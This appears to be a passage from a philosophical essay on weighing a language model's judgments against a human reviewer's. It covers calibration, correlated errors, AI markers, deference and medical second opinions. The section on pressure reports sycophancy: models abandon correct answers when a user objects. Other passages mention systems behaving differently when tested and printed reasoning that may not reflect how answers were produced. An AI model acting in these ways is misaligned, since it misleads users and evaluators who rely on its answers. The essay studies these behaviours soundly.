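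Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, used this measure to compare three language models with the forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. On 568 yes-or-no questions with known answers, the forecasters' combined prediction scored 0.084. Claude Sonnet scored 0.161, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.182 and GPT-4o 0.183. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Developers have since replaced these models, so the size of the gap may have changed. A user who has measured a consistent bias like this can correct for it.

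But she has to measure it on the kind of question she asks. When Wu and Xiao gave common words new meanings, their model's stated confidence didn't help tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Leaked answers and inflated marks

A model may do well on a test because its training text included the answers. Some of Spiro's questions dated from 2019, so the training text might have included the outcomes. He flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models gave the right answer with near certainty, and this flagged 27 per cent of the questions. Without them, GPT-4o's score worsened from 0.183 to 0.242, hardly better than always saying 50 per cent. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of leaks, since removing the questions a forecaster got confidently right would worsen any forecaster's score. The reviewer can avoid the problem by using unpublished reports that arrived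 after the model's training ended.

A score also becomes less informative once someone tries to raise it. If a supplier trained the model on the 200 test reports, the model could score 200 out of 200 without labelling new reports any better. The reviewer should therefore withhold the panel's labels from the supplier and use new reports if she repeats the test. A system may also behave differently when it detects a test, as the Volkswagen case showed.

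Using another language model as the marker creates a different problem, because the marker may favour models that make mistakes like its own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked nine models to mark other models' answers without an answer key. All nine markers showed this bias, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. One marker, Qwen2.5-72B, rated its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right 71 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B as right 67 per cent of the time. On a multiple-choice version with an answer key, Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B 41 per cent.

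Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that a marker accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. A human marker can do this too. If the reviewer had ignored the panel and marked the model against her own labels, the model would have scored 180, because she would have counted their shared mistakes as correct.

### Persuasive answers

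A convincing explanation is weak evidence that a model's answer is right, so it is a poor substitute for an answer key. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that current models are already highly persuasive, partly because they can sound coherent and authoritative even when they "hallucinate", or state falsehoods as fact.

Suppose the reviewer reads the model's explanation in each of their 20 disagreements, finds it convincing every time, and changes her label to match. She corrects ten mistakes and makes ten new ones, so she still scores 170. The explanations would help her only if they convinced her more often when the model was right than when it was wrong. She can test this by recording when an explanation changes her mind and comparing those changes with the panel's labels.

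Marchal and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose three conditions for trusting an AI agent as a source of knowledge. The first is demonstrable competence. Before agents are widely deployed in a field, they want agreed thresholds for that field and tests supervised by experts. An agent should be able to tell established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and should keep its knowledge up to date. For example, if it learns that there is a new pope, it should revise what it says about the Church's likely positions. The second is falsifiability. The agent must set out its evidence and reasoning so that others can find mistakes, and say what would change its conclusion. The third is "epistemically virtuous" behaviour, which includes being truthful, admitting the limits of its knowledge and revising its beliefs in response to evidence. Marchal and colleagues say that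 present models are often overconfident and don't seek the truth for its own sake.

These conditions are closer to Kelly's definition of a peer than to Elga's, because they include virtues as well as accuracy. But Marchal and colleagues define the virtues by what an agent reliably does, whatever its internal states, so the reviewer could test for them without first settling whether the model has beliefs. She might remove a crucial fact from a report and check whether the model responds that it doesn't have enough information to answer. Falsifiability is harder to establish, because it requires the model's stated reasons to be the reasons that produced its answer. Marchal and colleagues accept that the written reasoning of today's models often doesn't meet this requirement.

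### Bias in the person keeping score

The person comparing herself with the model may be biased too. Betts (2023), in *Epistemic Peers, Disagreement, and Biased Judgment*, argues that unconscious biases make people poor judges of who their peers are. In his version of the restaurant case, Bob and Anna each rate both of them 8 out of 10 for mental arithmetic. But Bob is overconfident and deserves 7, while Anna is underconfident and deserves 9, so they wrongly take each other for peers. On another evening, Anna has dressed for a gala, and her appearance leads Bob to overlook the effect of her last glass of wine. This is the halo effect, in which one attractive quality improves our opinion of unrelated ones. A model's fluent prose might have the same effect on the reviewer.

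People also misremember how often they have been right. Betts cites a study in which domestic partners each claimed to do more than 60 per cent of the housework. Bob may likewise remember his own successes more easily than Anna's, so even after years of shared dinners he won't be able to compare their records accurately unless somebody wrote the results down.

Betts concludes, perhaps rightly, that philosophers' advice about peer disagreement doesn't apply to most real disagreements about our cherished beliefs. The reviewer is in a better position, because she has a written record of 200 labels and a panel to mark them. She could still distort the comparison by leaving out reports she considers unfair, or by asking the panel to reconsider only the ones it marked her wrong on. She can prevent this by settling the list of reports and the rules for reconsidering them before anyone sees the scores.

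### Counting shared errors

Two judges can be equally accurate and still differ in how much they add to each other. The reviewer and the model each make 30 mistakes. If these were independent, she would expect the model to be wrong about 15 per cent of the reports that she gets wrong, so they would share

30 × 30 / 200 = 4.5

errors. In fact they share 20. Since there are only two labels, they give the same wrong label in all 20 cases and appear to confirm each other.

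Let w be the share of reports each judge gets wrong and s the share that both get wrong. They are both right about a share 1 − 2w + s of the reports, and they agree about that share plus s. So when they agree, the chance that they are right is

(1 − 2w + s) / (1 − 2w + 2s).

In the invented case, w is 0.15 and s is 0.10, so an answer they agree on has a 0.80/0.90, or 88.9 per cent, chance of being right. If their errors were independent, s would be 0.15², or 0.0225, and the chance would be 97.0 per cent. An exact copy of the reviewer would make all her mistakes and no others, so s would be 0.15 and the chance would be 85 per cent, the same as for her answer alone.

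| | Errors in the invented case | Independent errors | An exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 160 | 144.5 | 170 |
| They disagree | 20 | 51 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 4.5 | 30 |
| Right when they agree | 88.9% | 97.0% | 85% |
| Her errors that disagreement reveals | 10 | 25.5 | 0 |

Shared errors don't change how often the reviewer is right when she and the model disagree. She is right in half of the disagreements, whether there are 20 or 51. The model can therefore be her peer in Elga's sense even if it is almost a copy of her. If it shared 29 of her 30 errors, they would disagree about only two reports and each be right about one, but when they agreed, they would be right only 85.4 per cent of the time.

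If the scores differ slightly, however, shared errors make the difference matter more. Suppose the model scored 164 and shared 26 errors with the reviewer. They would disagree about 14 reports, and she would be right about 10 of them, or 71 per cent. If their scores were the same but their errors were independent, she would be right in only 55 per cent of their disagreements.

Goel and colleagues describe a standard measure of this overlap, called error consistency:

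k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

The observed figure is the share of cases on which the judges are both right or both wrong. In the invented case it is 180/200, or 0.90. The expected figure for independent judges of the same accuracy is 0.85² + 0.15², or 0.745. So k is (0.90 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or 0.61, on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same reports. Subtracting the expected figure is essential because two independent judges who are each right 90 per cent of the time will still be right or wrong together on 82 per cent of cases.

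Error consistency treats two different wrong answers to a question as the same. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, corrects this and also accounts for the probability each model gives to every answer. For two labels without probabilities, the two measures are identical, so CAPA would also be 0.61 here.

Some of the shared errors might be the panel's. If the panel had mislabelled ten of the 20 reports on which it marked both judges wrong, each judge's correct score would be 180. They would share ten of their 20 errors, compared with the two expected by chance, and error consistency would fall to 0.44. The reviewer should ask the panel to look at those 20 reports again, mixed with others so that it doesn't know which labels are in question. We will assume the panel does this and confirms its labels.

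### Whether different models make different errors

If the model repeats many of her mistakes, the reviewer might ask a second model from another company. The evidence suggests that this would often help less than she expects. Kim and colleagues examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a larger collection of 349 models, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent. (This measure wouldn't work for the reviewer's labels, because with only two labels, judges who are both wrong always agree.)

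Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They studied 130 models, using their own measure and comparing only models that had similar accuracy and came from different developers. The difficulty of the questions didn't seem to explain the trend, though they regard their search for a cause as preliminary.

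Hossain and colleagues confirmed the pattern in recent models. On RewardBench, the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. To show how much information this costs, the researchers estimate how many independent judges a group is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For the three models, this is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. In the invented case the correlation happens to equal the error consistency, 0.61, so the reviewer and her model are worth about 1.2 independent judges. The formula concerns how precisely the group's average error rate is known. It doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right.

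Similar losses appear in other tasks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that a panel of nine models was equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong about 51 of roughly 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation for Spiro's three forecasting models was 0.77, compared with the typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 he cites for human forecasters.

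Adding weaker models can make the errors more varied, but more independent judges are useful only if they are accurate enough. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, pairs of one leading model and one small open model had an average error correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the number of effective judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But this mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time on RewardBench, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 scored 93.3 per cent on their own. On PKU-SafeRLHF the mixed group did better, with 71.3 per cent against 68.0.

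### Errors that people and models share

None of these figures measures how many errors a model shares with a *person*. Two other studies suggest the overlap may be considerable. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people's and models' mistakes in everyday reasoning. In 15 of 22 combinations of question type and format, the answers of one small model, gemma-4-12b, matched individual people's answers as well as people's answers matched each other. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) also found that models and people make broadly similar kinds of error, although order affected the models less strongly and less consistently.

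Two judges can make the same kinds of error on different reports, so the reviewer still has to count the reports that both get wrong. She also needs to know why their errors coincide. Some may occur because a report leaves out a crucial fact. Any judge who saw only that report would struggle, so she needs the hospital file. Other errors may come from a habit that the model learned from human writing, and a differently trained judge might help with those.

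Spiro found some support for the idea that models inherit human biases. Before ChatGPT's release, the Metaculus forecasters tended to err in the same subject areas as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. However, the correlation is based on only five subject areas and disappeared in questions resolved after the release.

People may also start to copy the models' errors. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The human forecasts did move towards the models' predictions, but the effect disappeared once he accounted for both moving towards the truth. The study was too small to rule out a modest influence. The reviewer avoids the problem by finishing her labels before she sees the model's. If she looked first, even a model with independent errors could pass some of them on to her.

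### Aumann's theorem

Konigsberg raises a more basic objection to learning from a model's disagreement, which he develops from a theorem about rational agents. In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that two such agents can't "agree to disagree". Suppose that both start with the same probabilities P, which cover every way the world might be, and that each then receives some private information and updates by the rules of probability. Let q₁ and q₂ be their resulting probabilities for a claim. If q₁ and q₂ are common knowledge, then

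q₁ = q₂.

"Common knowledge" means that each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

For example, suppose someone rolls a fair four-sided die and it lands on 1. Maya learns only that the number is 1 or 2, and Tom learns only that it isn't 4. They are asked how likely it is that the number is either 1 or 4. Maya says 1/2 and Tom says 1/3. Tom learns nothing from her first answer, because she would also have said 1/2 if she had learned that the number was 3 or 4. But his answer shows Maya that the number isn't 4. If she had learned that it was 3 or 4, she would now say 0. Instead she repeats 1/2, so Tom can rule out 3 and moves to 1/2 as well. He got the information he lacked from how Maya responded to their disagreement, although neither told the other what they had seen.

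Konigsberg's undated draft *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?* argues that the theorem doesn't apply to language models. Two models have different parameters, so they don't start with the same probabilities, and either may give inconsistent answers when someone rephrases a question. But he thinks the fundamental reason is that they have no beliefs. A model that prints "the probability of rain is 70 per cent" has assigned a probability to a string of words, not to rain. Models also have no private observations that other models lack. Given the same prompt, they differ only in how their developers built them or in the random choice of words.

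Konigsberg calls the result "pseudo-disagreement". Tom and Maya can each infer something about the die from their disagreement, but when two models give different answers, he says, we learn something about the models and nothing about the world. He also says that if a person asks a model for a second opinion and changes her mind because it disagrees, she is responding to a signal with no bearing on the truth.

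### Evidence from a source without beliefs

Konigsberg seems right that the theorem doesn't apply, so it gives no reason to expect models that read each other's answers to converge on the truth. Their disagreement may still be informative, because a source can be informative without having beliefs. In an example of Kelly's that Betts discusses, two people's thermometers disagree, much as Christensen's two watches did. The readings are facts about the thermometers, but they are also evidence about the weather, because thermometers usually respond to it.

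Konigsberg himself mentions thermometers to show that tracking something isn't the same as believing it. That is true, but the model's labels are still evidence. In the invented case, half of the reports are serious. If the model's errors fall equally on both labels, learning that it has labelled a report "serious" raises the probability that the report is serious from 50 to 85 per cent. When the reviewer learns that the model disagrees with her, the probability that she is right falls from 85 to 50 per cent. If she had compared her judgment with a coin toss instead, a disagreement would have left that probability at 85 per cent. The model differs from the coin in its accuracy, which she can establish without deciding whether the model has beliefs.

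He holds that disagreement is valuable because it signals evidence that one party lacks. This would also imply that disagreement between human peers has no value, since Kelly defines peers as people who are equally familiar with the evidence. The diners in the restaurant have both seen the same bill, and their disagreement matters because it suggests that someone has made a mistake. If a model is given the same report as the reviewer, its disagreement can alert her to a mistake in the same way.

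He has a stronger case when he says that models agree because their developers built them in similar ways, so three matching answers aren't three separate confirmations. The studies of shared errors largely support this. Even so, agreement with the model raises the reviewer's chance of being right from 85 to 88.9 per cent.

### When disagreement predicts error

Konigsberg accepts that widely differing answers may indicate a difficult or ambiguous question, but he treats this as a fact about how the question relates to the models' training, not about the world. Yet if disagreement shows that an answer is likely to be wrong, it is evidence about whatever the answer describes. Researchers have tested whether disagreement predicts wrong answers.

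Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and a second model read the answer. They then measured how improbable the second model found each successive word or word fragment:

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ)).

Here T is the number of fragments in the answer, and p(yₜ) is the probability the second model assigned to fragment t, given the question and the earlier fragments. A high value means the second model was unlikely to write that answer. In the paper's example, the first model's confident answer is that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, but the second model assigns "1942" a low probability.

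The researchers tested such signals by calculating how often a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen right one. A useless signal would score 0.5. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the second model's surprise scored 0.73 on average, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model didn't have to be much better than the first, since the size of the gap in ability had no clear relation to how well the signal worked on this test.

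The advantage isn't universal. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, Llama-3-8B's surprise at its own answers predicted its errors better (0.885) than Qwen-7B's surprise at those answers (0.772). All the models were small, with at most about 8 billion parameters. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) reports a smaller advantage for disagreement between models on mathematics problems: 0.773 against 0.718 on one test and 0.851 against 0.817 on another.

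A second model seems most useful when the first gives the same answer every time. Repeating the question doesn't help then, as when Wu and Xiao's model gave the same wrong answer ten times out of ten. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that disagreement between models separates wrong answers from right ones best in these cases. These results suggest that disagreement between models carries some information about the world.

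Disagreement can't reveal an error that both judges make, however, and the most accurate models make many of the same errors. If the reviewer investigates all 20 of her disagreements with the model, she will find ten of her 30 mistakes. The other 20 are among the 180 reports on which the two agree, so one in nine of the agreed labels is wrong. To find out how common such errors are in new reports, she has to check some of the agreed labels as well. A random sample of 45 agreed labels would contain about five mistakes.

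## Deciding how much weight to give the machine's judgment

Even when the reviewer knows how often the model is right and how many errors it shares with her, she still has to decide what to believe about a particular report. Suppose she estimates a 0.8 probability that the report describes a serious event, and the model's estimate is 0.4. On the equal weight view, she should give the model's opinion as much weight as her own, but the view doesn't specify what the resulting probability should be.

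### Averaging and multiplying

The simplest rule is to take the average, which is 0.6. Mulligan applies this rule to an example in *Disagreement, Peerhood, and Three Paradoxes of Conciliationism*. He sees someone walking across the quad and is 0.6 confident that it is the dean, while a peer is 0.1 confident. Averaging lowers his confidence to 0.35, so he now thinks it probably isn't the dean.

Another rule is to multiply the odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 0.8 is 4:1 and 0.4 is 2:3. The rule is

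combined odds = (O₁ × O₂) / O₀,

where O₁ and O₂ are the two judges' odds and O₀ is the odds before anyone reads the report. Half of the reports in the invented case are serious, so O₀ is 1. The combined odds are 4 × 2/3, or 8:3, which is a probability of 0.73. Dividing by O₀ matters when the starting odds aren't even, because both judges have already taken them into account. If only one report in five were serious, O₀ would be 1/4 and the result would be 0.91. The model's 0.4 would then make the reviewer *more* confident, because it is twice the probability she would have given before reading anything.

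Multiplying is correct if both judges are well calibrated and their evidence is independent. Independence here means that once you know whether the event was serious, knowing one judge's opinion doesn't help you predict the other's. Suppose both say 0.8. Averaging leaves the probability at 0.8, while multiplying raises it to 0.94. If the reviewer has read the report and the model has seen only a separate laboratory result, 0.94 may well be right, since two pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. If both relied on the same sentence of the same report, the model's agreement adds nothing, and she should stay at 0.8. Averaging is a reasonable compromise when two judges share their evidence and she can't tell which of them has misread it.

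The reviewer and her model are somewhere in between. Each is right about 85 per cent of the reports. When they agree, averaging would make her 85 per cent confident and multiplying would make her 97 per cent confident, but the specialists' panel found that the labels they agreed on were right 88.9 per cent of the time. With a long enough record, she could do without either rule by looking up past reports to which she gave about 0.8 and the model about 0.4, and counting how many were serious. But two hundred reports would contain very few such cases, so for now she needs a rule and a rough idea of how much their evidence overlaps.

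### When the model is the better judge

Suppose the supplier replaces the model with one that labels 95 per cent of reports correctly, and that its errors are independent of the reviewer's. Out of 400 new reports, we would expect both to be right about 323 and both to be wrong about three. They would disagree about the other 74, and the model would be right about 57 of those, or 77 per cent. On Elga's definition, the model is now a better judge than the reviewer, not her peer. A model with 87 per cent accuracy would be right in 54 per cent of their disagreements, and one with 90 per cent accuracy would be right in 61 per cent. There is no exact point at which the model stops being her peer, since everyday standards of equality are fairly loose, as Kelly says of people's heights.

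Conciliationism still applies to unequal judges. In *Conciliationism and the Peer-Undermining Problem*, Gausselin notes that its defenders would have you move further towards a superior than towards a peer, and less towards an inferior. A plain average ignores this. If the new model labels a report "serious" and the reviewer doesn't, averaging 95 and 15 per cent gives 55 per cent, well below the 77 per cent that the count gives. Multiplying the odds, 19:1 by 3:17, gives the right answer here, 57:17, because the errors are independent.

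Shared errors would make the model's advantage in disagreements even larger. If all 20 of its errors in the 400 reports were also among the reviewer's 60, the model would be right every time the two disagreed.

### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about what to do with your own reasons once you have found a better judge. Zagzebski holds that an authority's verdict should replace them, a view called preemptionism. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, examines the same rule for machines. He cites Rico Hauswald to support the idea that some AI systems can be epistemic authorities, and defines "AI Preemptionism" as the view that an authoritative system's output should replace the user's own reasons for or against a claim.

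The main argument for preemptionism concerns track records. If a source is right more often than you are, mixing your own opinion with its verdict will tend to make you less accurate. The invented case supports this, up to a point:

| What the reviewer does in the 74 disagreements | Correct labels out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Keeps her own label | 340 |
| Tosses a coin | 360 |
| Follows the model | 380 |
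| Follows the model, except on 20 reports she picks at random | about 369 |
| Follows the model, except on 20 reports of which she is right about 12 | 384 |

Overruling the model helps a person only if she is right more than half the time when she does it. If she overrules it whenever she feels strongly, she may do worse than if she always followed it. But she can do better than that if she can recognise the cases the model handles badly.

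Lange rejects AI Preemptionism for three reasons. Each is a familiar objection to deferring to people, and he thinks each is stronger against deferring to machines. First, an authority may not have considered everything the user knows, and an AI system's impressive record can lead users to assume that it has. Second, preemption can trap people in a community that trusts the wrong sources, and an AI system may shape what its users see without their noticing. Third, preemption requires people to give up their own grounds for a belief, and an opaque system leaves them without new ones.

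He adds that AI systems lack the cues that help us notice when human experts fail, such as hesitation or accessible reasoning. This is partly out of date, since many models now print their reasoning, though it may not be the reasoning that produced the answer. Printed reasoning may even make the problem worse. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that it encourages people to think of a model as a superior mind and defer to it.

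On Lange's own "total evidence" view, the system's output is a further reason to weigh alongside one's own. He turns this into a procedure. The user should defer to an authoritative system unless one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
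- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This procedure is closer to preemptionism than it looks. Suppose the reviewer and the new model disagree about an ordinary report that both have read. The model has been tested on such reports and shows no bias, and the reviewer is less reliable than the model and has no extra information. None of the four conditions holds, so she should defer, as a preemptionist would say.

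The two views still differ about how confident she should be. She should be 95 per cent confident in the model's label if its verdict replaces her reasons, but 77 per cent confident if she adds the verdict to her reasons, because her disagreement is a sign that the model may have made a mistake. A preemptionist could let her treat the disagreement as evidence about the model's reliability on this occasion rather than about the patient, but her own judgment would then still affect her conclusion.

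This difference can change what she does. Suppose that failing to report a serious event is ten times as bad as reporting one needlessly. She should then report any event with more than a 1 in 11 chance (about 9 per cent) of being serious. Suppose also that the model labels an event "not serious" and she thinks it is serious. On the replacement view, the chance that it is serious is 5 per cent, so she would not report it. On the total evidence view, the chance is 23 per cent, so she should report it, even though the model is probably right. In this case adding seems clearly better than replacing, because replacing discards information she already has from reading the report.

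That information is useful only while she is good at her job. Lange worries that specialists who always defer will lose their skills, and he argues that his view helps prevent this because users have to stay alert for reasons to overrule the system. If the reviewer stopped labelling reports herself and her accuracy fell to 50 per cent, she would learn nothing from disagreeing with the model and would catch its mistakes only by luck.

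### Expert or instrument

Philosophers disagree about whether trusting an AI system is more like deferring to a doctor or relying on a thermometer. In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026), Eloïse Boisseau criticises the argument that, because AI systems and experts are both opaque, we should trust an AI system as a layperson trusts an expert. She denies that this shared opacity makes blind trust in a machine as reasonable as blind trust in a specialist. In a talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she also objects to describing these systems as "making decisions" or "issuing diagnoses".

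Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison is meant to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that the categories "scientific instrument" and "expert" need not exclude each other, and that AI may be a new case that belongs partly to both. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, had already argued that AI has features of both, and that the principles that entitle scientists to rely on deep learning are philosophically new.

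The reply depends on separating expertise from authority, which others do for independent reasons. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* points out that we can rely on an expert without believing what she says on her authority. For example, I might use a chemist's argument because I have checked it myself. *Experts or Authorities?* argues that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, but that a person who uses an AI system skilfully can form a "hybrid" agent with it that is both an expert and an authority. In the invented case, the reviewer alone gets 340 labels right and the model alone gets 380, but together they get 384 if she overrules it skilfully, so someone might want to assess the pair.

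Lange accepts machine authorities more directly. He finds it intuitive that AI systems already serve as authorities, and he treats this as evidence against definitions of authority that require beliefs. A critic could reply that these systems are only very useful instruments, which would make the intuition weak evidence. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* takes this more sceptical view. Patients trust clinicians because of their training and experience, whereas trust in a machine should depend on its design, its calibration and users' confidence in what it can do.

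The probability is 77 per cent whichever side is right, but the two comparisons suggest different precautions. With an instrument, the reviewer would check that she is using it within its calibrated range. With an expert, she would ask for reasons and look for conflicts of interest. A language model seems to need both kinds of check. Like an instrument, it can fail outside the range of its tests, but it can also argue persuasively for a wrong answer.

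### A peer who says you are the better judge

A source can also express an opinion about its own reliability. Mulligan imagines that he counts Jimmy as his peer, both about a disputed question and about who is whose peer. Jimmy then says, "I'm not your intellectual equal", and advises Mulligan to ignore his opinions. According to conciliationism, Mulligan should become less confident that Jimmy is his peer. But this lower confidence gives him a reason to discount Jimmy's opinions, including the one about peerhood, so his confidence should go back up.

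Mulligan, who supports conciliationism, admits that he has no good answer. He thinks making beliefs about peers immune to disagreement would be arbitrary, because we misjudge people at least as easily as we misjudge anything else.

In Gausselin's numerical version of the puzzle, Tom is 0.9 confident that Jimmy is his peer, and Jimmy is 0.1 confident of it. Tom averages the two and arrives at 0.5, so he no longer believes that Jimmy is a peer, although that belief was his reason for averaging. Aleks Knoks has replied that this isn't a special problem for conciliationism, because it arises whenever someone tells you something that implies they are unreliable. He thinks it can be right to move towards a peer's view and, as a result, stop regarding them as a peer.

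Gausselin finds the reply reasonable but thinks there is a deeper problem. Suppose Tom rejected a philosophical theory, then suspended judgment because Jimmy accepted it. If Jimmy now says he is not Tom's peer, conciliationism seems to require Tom to do two incompatible things. He should keep suspending judgment, since someone who is in fact his peer disagrees with him, and he should go back to rejecting the theory, since he no longer believes Jimmy is his peer. Elga addressed a related problem, in which philosophers disagree about conciliationism itself, by arguing that a basic method for weighing evidence has to be dogmatic about its own correctness. Gausselin answers that nobody can be dogmatic about peers, because peerhood is an ordinary matter of fact. For example, a friend might be your peer when sober but not when drunk.

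The puzzle is easier for the reviewer to handle because peerhood is an empirical matter. It arises only if Jimmy is a peer about peerhood as well as about the disputed question. Mulligan thinks it would be unusual for someone to be only one of these, but it may be normal for a language model. The original model's 170 correct labels don't show that it can assess itself, and models have proved poor at predicting their own behaviour. If the model prints "You are the expert, so I defer to your judgment", the reviewer should give this less weight than one of its labels. She already has better evidence about which of them is the more reliable judge, since each was right in ten of their 20 disagreements.

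### Models that give way under pressure

Models also give up particular answers when a user objects. Researchers call a tendency to prefer agreeable answers to accurate ones "sycophancy". *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly names London as the capital of the UK. When the user replies, "This is completely false", the model apologises and changes its answer to Edinburgh.

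To measure how models respond to disagreement, the researchers wrote, with help from GPT-5.2, 210 questions about health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history. After each model answered a question, they sent it a scripted objection. Some objections disputed the facts, while others attacked the model's competence, its sources or its right to give advice, in mild, medium or strong terms. Fourteen models produced 32,340 replies.

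| What happened to the original claim | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| The model kept it | 65% |
| The model softened or modified it | 18.4% |
| The model dropped it | 15.1% |
| The model replaced it with another | 1.5% |

GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8 per cent of replies, while DeepSeek 7B, a much smaller model, did so in 40 per cent. However, the models' overall patterns of response did not follow their level of capability. Polite wording was a poor guide to whether a model had changed its answer. Models validated the user in 85 per cent of replies, and they kept the original claim in 59 per cent of the replies that contained an apology.

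A second language model classified the replies. It agreed with a human expert about what happened to the claim in 71 per cent of a sample, but two human experts agreed with each other in only 69 per cent, mostly because it is hard to say how much a claim has changed. The figures also describe how models behave, not whether they were right to give way. Alnasser and colleagues accept that the right response depends on whether the first answer was correct.

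They also cite earlier studies that did measure accuracy. In a 2024 study, models reversed about 46 per cent of their answers when asked "Are you sure?", and their accuracy fell by 17 per cent on average. Two 2025 studies found that models changed their positions and became less accurate under sustained pressure. Another study from that year found that models were overconfident in their first answers but overreacted to contradiction, so the same model could seem stubborn in one conversation and compliant in the next.

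An objection such as "That's completely false" contains no evidence about the disputed matter. If the model changes its answer after such an objection, the reviewer learns something about the report only if the model does so more often when it was wrong. Suppose she objects in all 20 of her disagreements with the original model, which was wrong in ten and right in ten. If it changes its answer in eight of the cases where it was wrong and four of those where it was right, she is right in eight of the 12 cases where it changes, or 67 per cent, compared with 50 per cent across all 20. If it changes six answers in each group, she learns nothing from the changes. If it changes its answer every time she objects, every disagreement disappears and she ends with her original 170 correct labels and an undeserved feeling of support.

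She should therefore record the model's first answer and treat that as its opinion. If she thinks the model overlooked something, she can start a new session and add the missing fact to the report without revealing which label she prefers.

Models may also respond to an objection by referring the user to an outside source or expert. Alnasser and colleagues found that they did this in 57 per cent of replies about health advice, compared with 6 per cent of replies to factual questions on all subjects. A referral is sensible advice for a worried patient but less useful to a doctor or a safety reviewer, who may be the kind of expert the model recommends. It also isn't evidence that the model's original answer was wrong.

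### Second opinions in medicine

Doctors already ask colleagues for second opinions on difficult cases. An AI system could provide these more cheaply, but somebody has to decide what happens when it disagrees with the doctor. Lange cites Kempt and Nagel (2022), who argue in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* for using a human second opinion to resolve such disagreements.

In the invented case, the reviewer and her original model disagree about 20 of 200 reports. Suppose she follows this policy and sends those 20 to a colleague who is right 85 per cent of the time and whose errors are independent of hers and the model's. He settles 17 correctly, so the number of reports judged correctly rises from 170 to 177, although he has read only a tenth of them. The 20 errors that she shares with the model remain, because she sends him only the reports on which they disagree.

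With the better model the benefit is smaller. The colleague would read 74 of the 400 reports and settle about 63 of them correctly. The total would rise from 380, if she simply followed the model, to about 386. His help raises the total only if he is right in more than 77 per cent of the disputed cases. These are likely to be harder than average, so he may not reach his usual 85 per cent. A hospital would need to check his accuracy on such cases before assuming that a human should always have the deciding vote.

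The policy also works only if the doctor reaches a diagnosis before seeing the system's. If she looks at the system's answer first and adopts it, there will be no disagreement to refer to a colleague. She may be tempted to do this because agreeing saves her the consultation. Alnasser and colleagues cite experiments in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who stayed engaged with the reasoning.

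Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that when the stakes are high, the opacity of an AI system can keep a doctor from knowing that its diagnosis is right, even though such systems are often very reliable. A doctor who accepts this could still be 95 per cent confident in a system's diagnosis and act on it. But she would have a reason to look for further evidence before an irreversible treatment, especially if she can't tell which features of the case produced the diagnosis.

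Lange thinks few current systems meet his conditions for deference. Medical imaging systems with a narrow task come closest, if they have passed rigorous clinical validation and doctors have an established way to question unusual results. A general language model that answers every kind of medical question has a much less clearly defined area of competence, so a good record on one kind of case gives less assurance about another.

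### Responsibility for the decision

Suppose the reviewer follows the better model on a disputed report, and her original judgment turns out to have been right. It was reasonable for her to believe the model, since it is right in 77 per cent of their disagreements, but she may still have to answer for the label.

The probabilities alone don't settle what to do. Someone has to decide how much worse it is to miss a serious event than to report a harmless one, and the model's accuracy doesn't answer that. If the reviewer had treated the two mistakes as equally bad, she would have followed the model on every ordinary disagreement. If she treats a missed event as ten times worse, she should report some events that are probably not serious. If the company relies on the model's labels alone, it has still decided how to weigh the two mistakes, perhaps without noticing.

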